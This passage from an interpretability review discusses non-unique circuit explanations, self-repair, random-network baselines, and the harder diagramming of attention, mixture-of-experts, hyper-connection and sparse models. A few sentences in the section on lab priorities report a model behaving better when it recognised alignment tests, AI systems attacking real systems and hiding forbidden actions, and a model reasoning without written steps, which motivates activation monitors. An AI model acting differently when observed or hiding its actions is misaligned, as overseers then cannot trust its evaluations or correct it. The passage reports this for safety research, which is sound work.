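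Their most extreme circuit has three edges, running from the input to the first MLP layer, then to a single attention head near the end of the model, then to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of whatever name it attends to. Nothing in the three-edge circuit determines where the head attends, so it probably spreads its attention evenly. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" about twice as much. If this is right, the circuit uses a different method from the one Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

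These three edges may still be an essential core that all good circuits share, since circuits for the whole task averaged only 52% without them. Chen and colleagues reject this because they found good circuits without the three edges after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. The answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed by copying a name from a fixed position.

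Older search methods gave unstable results too. ACDC's circuits changed when the researchers altered the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, and those from edge attribution patching changed with the names in the prompts. The results for edge pruning suggest that one reason for the variety is that a less demanding test allows more circuits to pass. The least similar pair overlapped by 34% when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, but by 6.4% when they only had to get the task right.

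### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why rival circuits should exist. It relies on a network having far more possible circuits than noticeably different outputs. For example, there are 252 ways to choose five edges out of ten, so if the outputs of these circuits fall into only 100 distinguishable groups, some circuits must share a group. A large enough group must also contain two circuits with few edges in common.

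The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is local linearity, which means that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output scores regardless of which other edges are present. The second is a decision margin, which means that the model's chosen answer leads by at least some minimum amount on every prompt. If the chosen answer leads by 3 and a circuit changes no score by more than 1, that answer still leads by at least 1, so the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

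Local linearity is hard to accept for circuits that leave out 96% of the edges, because what a neuron or an attention head does depends on all its inputs. The counting argument also weakens as prompts are added. The proof treats each attention head or MLP layer as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. Even with only two distinguishable outputs per prompt, 156 prompts would allow 2^156 combinations of outputs, so no two circuits would have to produce the same combination.

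Two circuits in the same group agree with each other, but both may differ from the full model. The proof rules this out only by assuming that the circuits stay close to the model's scores. The theorem therefore describes a way that rival circuits could arise, but the evidence that they exist in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

### Backup heads

GPT-2 small's backup name movers are a well-known case of redundancy. They are mostly inactive until researchers disable the main name movers. Chen and colleagues cite later work by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who called this kind of self-repair the hydra effect.

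Self-repair makes ablation misleading. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of "Mary", and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, so it looks unimportant. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 3. A researcher who tested one head at a time and drew only heads with an effect above 1 would leave both out of the diagram.

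Path patching can avoid this problem. If the researcher changes only what the output receives directly from the first head, the backup still gets its normal signal and stays inactive, so the measured effect is the full 3. Researchers can also remove heads in groups, but there are soon too many groups to test. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which form 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets.

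Two routes can also be active at the same time, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, calls this "overdetermination", a term from philosophy. For example, if a later part of the network passes on the larger of two signals and both are 3, removing either signal has no effect. A diagram with only the first route then scores as well as one with only the second. A search for the smallest circuit will keep only one route, and which one it keeps may depend on the order of the tests or on the random seed.

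Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their three edges. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The three edges form a chain, so removing one should stop whatever the chain does. The extra damage from removing a second must come from other routes through the same parts, and the diagram doesn't show those routes.

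### One circuit, several scores

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers treat the rest of the network. In an invented example, a part inside the circuit sends 2, a part outside it sends 3, and a later part inside the circuit computes ReLU(2 + 3 − 1) = 4. On the corrupted prompts, the outside part sends 2 instead of 3.

| Replacement for the outside part | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
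| Its average on normal prompts, 3 | 4 | 100% |
| Its value on a corrupted prompt, 2 | 3 | 75% |
| Zero | 1 | 25% |

The circuit is the same in every row. Replacing the rest of the model's activations with their average tests whether the circuit carries the information that varies between prompts, while setting them to zero tests whether the circuit could do the job alone. Chen and colleagues note that circuits found with replacement activations typically stop working when the rest of the model is set to zero, because the replacements supply much of what the circuit needs.

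The choice of what replaces the parts outside a circuit also affects which circuit a search finds. With the same threshold on the name task, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when it used activations from corrupted prompts and 2,195 when it used zeros. The larger circuits had 87.5% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the smaller ones. So a figure such as "87% of the model's performance" means little unless the reader knows what replaced the other parts.

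### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that matched the emotions in the pictures. They had compared a great many points in the scan without correcting for the number of comparisons. If there is nothing to find and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 comparisons will produce about 50 false alarms.

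*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. It demonstrates this by feeding 300 film reviews to a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance, even though the network itself had learned nothing.

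The usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. The classifier is a harder case, because even random weights pass on some information about the words in the input. A classifier that gets 65% right on a trained network beats the 50% expected from guessing, but that result is much less impressive if the same classifier gets 62% on a random network. Circuits have the same problem, since Méloux and colleagues found valid explanations for random networks too. Sparse autoencoders also find readable features in random transformers.

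The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomized copies of the network and check whether the trained network scores higher. A small number of copies can be enough. With 20, the probability that the trained network outscores them all by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. Other comparisons are narrower. Randomizing a single layer shows whether the result depends on what that layer learned, and testing a half-trained copy shows whether the structure existed before the behaviour appeared.

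*The Tangled Web They Weave* shows why such a check is worth doing. Its method searches for groups of neurons that jointly affect another neuron, in small networks that sort points on graph paper into its four quarters. Counting the affected neuron, these groups had at most three members in hand-built networks and up to five in trained ones. The map for one quarter in the trained networks contained 365 neurons, links and larger groups, compared with at most 23 in the hand-built networks. A reader could easily conclude that training had produced a complex organization.

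Randomly initialized networks gave maps of about the same size. Three of their 24 maps also contained groups of five, and for one of the two layouts, five of the 12 random maps were larger than the trained network's map for the same quarter. These networks have only seven or eight hidden neurons, all depending on the same two inputs, so many of the neurons would change together whatever their weights. *The Tangled Web They Weave* concludes that the size of a map doesn't show that training produced its structure. The particular connections might still differ in a meaningful way.

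Beating random networks shows that training made a difference, but not that the diagram is the right one, because a trained network could have thousands of circuits that all pass the same test.

### Does a diagram have to be unique?

Several diagrams of one behaviour can all be true if they describe it at different levels. A diagram of attention heads and a diagram of learned features may both be right about how a model finishes a sentence. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but it doesn't explain away their results, because they compared explanations of the same kind, for the same behaviour, at the same level. In one diagram a certain neuron computes OR, and in another the same neuron computes something else.

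A second reply is that a diagram only needs to predict the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues give an example from a dispute about methods that edit activations along chosen directions. Makelov and colleagues warned that such edits can activate normally dormant pathways, making the resulting explanation of the model inaccurate. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that researchers could still use the explanation to predict and control the model's output.

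Judging a diagram by whether it predicts the effects of interventions is reasonable. Any accurate diagram of the Dallas prompt, however it divides the steps, has to allow for the answer "Sacramento" after the swap to California. But two explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far can make different ones on the next. The two readings of the XOR circuit predicted the same output for every possible input, and their predictions differed only when someone copied an activation from one run to another. The standard is therefore incomplete until researchers specify which interventions a diagram must predict.

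*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a procedure for choosing between explanations. Researchers first state what questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Once these are fixed, which explanation does best is a matter of fact, and if several tie, researchers should report all of them. The paper adds that people who believe a network runs one true algorithm need this procedure just as much, because they need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

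Choosing the simplest circuit can rule out some competing explanations, but it doesn't always leave only one. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, more than one circuit remained even when they kept only the sparsest ones. They also ask whether it makes sense to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

A behaviour can have more than one correct diagram, and how much this matters depends on what the diagram is for. Any one reliable sign of a behaviour is enough to detect it, but removing it requires dealing with every route that could produce it, including backups that are inactive until the main route is gone. A diagram of one sufficient circuit would give false confidence to someone trying to remove the behaviour.

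Without retraining the model, researchers can repeat a search with different seeds, different names in the prompts and a different order of tests, then report which edges recur. An edge that appears nearly every time deserves more trust than one that appears once, though it may also reflect a bias in the search method, as the effect of Chen and colleagues' overlap penalty suggests.

### Why two laboratories changed course

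Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved effort away from complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Arthur Conmy, who helped create ACDC, co-wrote the post. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that interpretability's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. It didn't rule out reaching the more ambitious goal with more time.

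The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few features. Nanda and colleagues now consider that way of judging progress a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part it didn't. The team now sets a concrete task for each project and uses the simplest method that works.

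Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a diagram of the circuit that used this direction.

Some readers disagreed with the change. One argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance by their uses, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled to meet such a requirement.

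A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

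One reason Lindsey gives is that someone has to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, so the team wants monitors that read activations directly.

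## What changes because the connections are learned?

Training sets the connections in a neural network, whereas an engineer designs a radio's wiring before it is built. Unlike a radio's wiring, the network's connections change as training continues, attention heads compute some of them anew for each input, and some recent models also learn how strongly each layer's output reaches later layers. For each of these reasons, a diagram of the network needs information that a radio schematic can leave out.

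### Wires and weights

Most pairs of components in a chip have no wire between them. If a circuit diagram shows no path from one component to another, the first can't affect the second. But a standard neural network layer joins every input to every neuron. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million connections, all present before training. Training changes only their weights, so a diagram of the connections would look the same for a trained network and a random one.

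In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. On this view, a network's layout corresponds to a processor's wiring, which is the same whatever program is running.

Even a complete diagram of a processor explains less than one might expect. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the chip while it ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation offered much better conditions than any brain, with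 only one physical type of transistor, no random noise and no limit on experiments.

In one test, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor", which they call "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't. The program defines the game, and it isn't in the chip's wiring.

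Ablation in neural networks can lead to the same mistake. If removing an attention head lowers performance on only one of three tested tasks, the head may still do something general that the other two tasks don't require.

Analysing the wiring directly didn't explain the chip either. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into groups with similar connections, such as those that store a state and those that control the chip's registers. These groups reflected real patterns, but they didn't show how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

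The simulation was accurate enough to run the games, but it still required the diagram and exact knowledge of how a transistor responds to its inputs. Researchers have the equivalent for a neural network from the start, since anyone with the weights can run the model, but they lack an explanation of how it works.

Maps of brains usually show which cells connect but not how each cell and synapse responds. Seol (2026) points out in *The Giant Hippocampus* that biologists have had a complete map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but the map alone has never fully explained the worm's behaviour.

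Such a map can still support good predictions if researchers also know what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a model of the parts of the fruit fly's visual system that detect motion. They built the model from the measured connections among 64 cell types, then trained it to detect movement by adjusting the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses. Its predictions agreed with recordings of real neurons from 26 studies. They also found that this approach is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected. Missing connections rule out many ways of doing the task, so a fully connected layer, which has none missing, leaves almost all of them possible.

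A diagram of a trained network has to give the sign and size of each weight it shows. It should also state whether a missing arrow means a weight of zero or one too small to draw. A thousand omitted inputs that contribute 0.01 each add up to 10, ten times as much as a drawn input that contributes 1.

### Parts that change jobs

A chip's wiring doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but developers often train a language model further after researchers have studied it, which changes its connections. A diagram of one version could therefore be wrong for the next.

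In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how much circuits change over 300 billion tokens of training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each of which has 154 saved copies from different points in training. The four tasks included choosing between "John" and "Mary" and completing a range of years. For each saved copy, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

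Individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. A head in layer 5 raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

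To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers worked out the steps of the "John" and "Mary" circuit at the end of training. They then measured how important each step was in earlier copies:

importance of a step = effect of removing its heads ÷ effect of removing all heads that could supply the same input

Suppose removing every head that feeds the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and removing only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2. The S-inhibition step then has an importance score of 60%. In the real models, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. No score changed sharply when heads exchanged functions.

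So the network kept performing the same steps, but with different parts. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The scores were well below 100%, so other mechanisms may also have been involved, and those could have changed without anyone noticing. The researchers also tracked the steps in detail for only one task.

The steps were also similar in models of different sizes, and name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size. But unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads. Pythia's heads for lowering the score of a repeated name helped it choose correctly, while the negative name movers in GPT-2 small worked against the right answer. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, whose parts changed less during training, though in a task about choosing "he" or "she", the parts could still change considerably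 late in training.

All four tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may well show a different pattern. They also studied only initial training, not finetuning.

A circuit diagram should therefore name the exact version of the model it describes and list each part's role separately from its position. After more training, name movers may still copy the right name, but a head in layer 4 that was a name mover may no longer be one. Researchers need to check which heads now have which roles before using an old diagram on a new version.

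### Connections computed for each input

Ordinary electronics can also send a signal to different places at different times, but the schematic shows the switch and the wire that controls it. In a transformer, the attention heads do the switching, and most circuit diagrams show only the result.

An attention head works out its shares of attention from a score for each available token. Leaving out a scaling constant, the calculation is

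score of token j = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

share of token j = e^(score of j) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all available tokens

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at the current token, and xⱼ is the stream at the token the head may attend to. Training fixes the matrices W_Q and W_K, but the two streams depend on the text.

Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 0. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, their shares of its attention are 20.1 ÷ 21.1 = 0.95 and 1 ÷ 21.1 = 0.05. If either token would contribute 2 units to a later feature at full attention, the first contributes 1.9 and the second 0.1. If the scores are 0 and 3 on another prompt, the shares and contributions are reversed, and the thick arrow moves to the other token even though the weights haven't changed.

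Training fixes a rule for making connections rather than a particular connection. In a model with a single attention layer, researchers can write each head's rule as a table with a score for every pair of tokens. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues note. In deeper models, a table of tokens isn't enough, because the residual streams also contain the results of earlier layers.

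### Drawing the rule

Attribution graphs originally left this rule out by freezing the attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to add the missing explanation. They first use sparse autoencoders to describe the residual stream at each token as a sum of features. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

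contribution of a pair = activation at the current token × activation at the other token × strength of the pair

The strength of a pair comes from the head's fixed matrices. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the strength is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. The full sum also includes terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Sorting the pairs by how much they add to the score gives a readable list of reasons for a head's attention.

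Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to each arrow. This is difficult when an arrow spans many layers, because the signal can pass through a chain of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are 13⁴ = 28,561 possible routes across four layers. They therefore put features at every layer, so each arrow covers only one step. But arrows through MLP layers then rely on an approximation again, which may hold only for the prompt in question.

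One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, which was correct but didn't explain why the model had attended to "Sally" rather than another word. The new method showed that the relevant heads give a higher score to any name, and separately to the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads supply the information that Sally is an aunt by attending from a first name to a title just before it, such as "Aunt".

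To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads calculate their scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence for the rule, because "Sally" was still in the prompt for the heads to copy. The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the others, they had to change fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise make up for the loss, so attention rules can have backups too.

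A diagram that leaves out the attention heads can miss how two computations differ. For example, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong arrows ran from similar features on the word "banana" to a feature that judged the statement, but the heads carrying them differed. The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model works out that bananas are yellow and compares this with the colour in the question.

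One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. "Yellow" and "banana" raise the attention score in the first set and lower it in the second, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one when calculating these scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A diagram that combined all the heads into one arrow would not show the step that decides the answer.

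The method explains scores more completely than shares, because a token's share also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the earlier example, the first token had a score of 3 and a share of 0.95. If a third token also scores 3, the first token's share falls to 0.49, even though its own features haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores of the other tokens but still have to pick out the important ones by hand. Many models also adjust the scores for the distance between tokens, and the features don't capture this adjustment.

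Long lists of feature pairs may also have a simpler structure. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes the space in which an attention head compares tokens and splits it into a few interpretable parts. The head gives two tokens a high score when their features align in one of these parts. In language models, the method found parts for categories of things and for "binding", or what belongs with what.

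An arrow through attention is accurate only if it is labeled with the name of the head, the main feature pairs behind the attention score, and any strong competitors. Without these labels, it shows only where information moved on one prompt.

### Experts that switch on and off

Mixture-of-experts models also select connections for each token, but an expert that the router doesn't select contributes nothing, whereas ordinary attention gives every available token at least a tiny share of the weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them (4.6%) for any one token.

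Suppose a router picks only the expert with the highest score, and two experts score 2.1 and 2.0. If a slightly different prompt raises the second score to 2.2, the router switches to the second expert, and one whole set of neurons replaces another. A method that estimates effects from gradients would miss this switch, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes while the selected expert stays the same.

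Seol notes that the experts in such a model all have the same structure. Only their weights differ, so a drawing of the layout would show a row of identical boxes. A circuit diagram has to show which experts were active and what in the input made the router choose them. Otherwise, readers may mislabel a neuron, as with the apparent detector of medical nouns.

Attention can involve a similar selection. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot switched 24 of the 93 layers in its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which restricts attention to a selected set of earlier tokens. In these layers, a token with a high score might still receive no attention because an earlier step excluded it.

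### Learned paths between layers

In an ordinary transformer, the residual connections are fixed. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and every later layer receives that output at full strength, apart from rescaling. The usual calculation of virtual weights relies on this.

Some recent models use hyper-connections instead, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares them to a memory that each layer reads from and writes to. Three sets of numbers control each attention or MLP layer's access. The read weights combine the streams into one input, the write weights distribute the output among the streams, and a mixer moves some of each stream's contents into the others:

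layer output = F(read weights × old streams)

new streams = mixer × old streams + write weights × layer output

Suppose two streams hold the values 4 and 0, and a layer reads half of each, so its input is 2. The mixer keeps 90% of each stream and adds 10% of the other, which gives 3.6 and 0.4. If F, the layer's computation, outputs 1 and the layer writes only to the first stream, the new values are 4.6 and 0.4.

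In the original design, repeated mixing could make signals grow out of control. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, reports amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers allowed no negative numbers in the mixer and made every row and column add up to 1, so that mixing can't amplify the streams. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses this version, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model that uses a modified form of it.

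With hyper-connections, a virtual weight needs an extra factor:

virtual weight = (read weights × mixers in between × write weights) × ordinary virtual weight

The part in brackets is a single number, the factor that multiplies the ordinary virtual weight. Suppose one layer writes only to the first stream and a later layer reads only from the second. With one of the 90–10 mixers between them, the factor is 0.1, so an ordinary virtual weight of 2 becomes 0.2. With two mixers, the factor is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and with ten it is about 0.45. The connection gets stronger as the layers get further apart, which never happens with plain addition.

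This factor is the same for all the features that one layer sends to another at a given token, so it doesn't change which connections between those two layers are strongest. It can change how those connections compare with connections between other layers. The factor also varies from token to token, because the model computes the read weights, write weights and mixers partly from the streams themselves. A model with 43 transformer layers has 86 attention and MLP layers, so a complete description would need 3,655 factors for every token, one for each pair of layers.

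### How a real model uses its streams

A trained model may use much less of this flexibility than the design allows. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the four streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each attention or MLP layer mostly used about two of them, and the most heavily used stream changed with depth. A typical mixer replaced about 9% of each stream with content from the others in the first half of the model, but only about 2% in the second half.

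The researchers then changed parts of this system without retraining the model. They measured the effect on six tests and on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better):

| Change | Perplexity | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.2% |
| No mixing in the second half | 11.37 | 84.3% |
| No mixing anywhere | 15.88 | 80.9% |
| First-half mixers fixed at their averages | 11.18 | 84.0% |
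| Only the two largest read weights kept | 12.51 | 81.3% |
| Only the two largest write weights kept | 12.72 | 77.6% |

Mixing in the first half matters, even though each step moves only a little. But it hardly needs to vary between tokens, because replacing each mixer with its average raised perplexity by just 0.2%. A diagram of this model could therefore use fixed mixers in the first half and none in the second without losing much accuracy.

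The read and write weights are harder to simplify. Within a passage of text, around 90% of tokens typically had the same top-weighted stream at a given layer, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test fixing these weights at their averages. Dropping the smaller weights can also do damage that is hard to see in an average score. When only the two largest write weights were kept, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 96% to 58%.

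Other studies have also found little mixing. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the mixers in three related designs ended up doing almost nothing. But developers may change this. *cmHC* (2026) proposes a design that forces the streams to mix more, though it warns that too much mixing makes them hard to tell apart. Leaving the mixers out of a diagram would be a much larger error for a model with this design.

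Researchers also can't merge two streams in a diagram just because their contents look alike. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, then set two streams at a time to zero and restored one of them. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar contents, but when the researchers removed both, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%. The model is weak and answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. The method would still apply, and few others work on models with several streams, since most interpretability tools assume a single one.

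### Attention over earlier layers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace plain addition in a different way. They argue that if every layer keeps adding to one stream, the total grows with depth and each layer's contribution becomes diluted. In their design, each layer instead attends to the outputs of earlier layers, much as a head attends to earlier tokens:

layer input = share₁ × output₁ + share₂ × output₂ + …

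Each layer has a learned query, which the model compares with the earlier outputs to score them. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0, their shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. In an ordinary transformer, each would count once. An ordinary virtual weight of 2 from the first output becomes 2 × 0.79, or about 1.6.

The shares also make an arrow's weight depend on layers outside its route. If a fourth output also scores 2, the first output's share falls to 0.44 and its virtual weight to about 0.9. With plain addition, a new layer can't weaken an existing direct connection this way. Learned shares can also make an output less available to some later layers than to others, so one layer may use almost none of it and the next may rely on it.

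Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a model with 48 billion parameters, mainly using a version that groups layers into blocks to reduce computing requirements. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger model that uses this version, with four transformer layers in each block. Outputs within a block add up as usual, and later blocks attend only to the total. This simplifies a diagram because all the layers in a finished block share one factor.

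For any of these models, a diagram for a single prompt should include the factors applied to each token, and a diagram of the whole network should give their averages and how much they vary. Methods for separating useful connections from interference weights would also need these factors, because two features can have a large ordinary virtual weight even if almost nothing passes between their layers.

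## Can the connections be made simple enough to draw?

In the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied, the helpful connections outnumbered the model's parameters, so removing interference weights would still not leave a readable diagram. Researchers have tried two other ways to get one, which are training a network that has few connections to begin with and dividing an ordinary trained network's weights into parts that each do one job.

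### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the first route in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

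A neuron in an ordinary model of this width can read from all 2,048 numbers, or channels, in the residual stream, so the model can spread a concept over many of them. A neuron with only a handful of weights can't read a concept spread that widely, so a model made of such neurons does better if it keeps each concept in a few channels.

The diagrams are as fine-grained as possible. A node is a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another is drawn as three nodes and two edges.

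Even a sparse model has too many edges to draw, so Gao and colleagues also pruned it separately for each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. They learned an on–off switch for every node, looking for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed the other nodes at their average activation over the training data.

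### How the model closes a quotation

In one task, a string in the code begins with either a double or a single quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its main parts work as follows:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| First neuron, in the first MLP layer | Writes a positive number for an opening double quote and a negative one for a single quote |
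| Second neuron, in the same layer | Writes a positive number for either kind of opening quote |
| Key, in a later attention head | Reads the second neuron's signal, which marks where the quote is |
| Query, in the same head | Has the same positive value whatever the text |
| Value, in the same head | Reads the first neuron's signal, which gives the type of quote |
| Output channel | Carries the type to the current position, where it decides between the two closing marks |

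Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens. The attention scores are then 6 and 0, so the opening quote gets e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 10), or about 98%, of the head's attention. If the value at the opening quote is 1, the head outputs 0.98 and the model predicts a double quote. If the value is −1, the head outputs −0.98 and the model predicts a single quote.

In ordinary code, the output channel is also positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, although Gao and colleagues chose this node as an especially clear example. The diagram doesn't fully describe its parts, because the two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network and this task uses nine of them.

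A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end in one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list within a list. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. But if the same nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model should mistakenly close only one.

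Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model. They also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting a stray open bracket in an earlier comment. These tests are convincing because nothing in the task suggests that a long list would cause an error. Even so, the parts involved have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that they could have traced this circuit without a specific task to guide them.

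### The cost of sparsity

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same training loss. Gao and colleagues also confirmed that the full model did much worse on a task when they removed the nodes in that task's circuit.

Fewer nonzero weights make the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, since it has more possible connections and fewer nonzero ones per neuron. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe doing so as a challenge in their November 2026 survey.

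Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Better training methods could reduce this, but part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion otherwise. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered through its matrices, so the chip can't multiply them at the faster rate. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

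### Linking sparse connections to existing models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could be used to explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this by training the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate activations from one model to the other before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewards the pair when a computation that starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other gives nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

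Researchers can then change a readable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. When they did this with the node for the type of quotation mark, a four-layer dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a node for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model uses similar information to the sparse one, but they don't show that the two have the same circuit.

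Another way to explain an existing model is to simplify the connections in its replacement. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained transcoders for the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, together with sparse autoencoders for its attention layers. Each virtual weight between two features has a mask of 1 or 0, which training sets once for all inputs:

input to a feature = sum of (mask × virtual weight × activation of an earlier feature)

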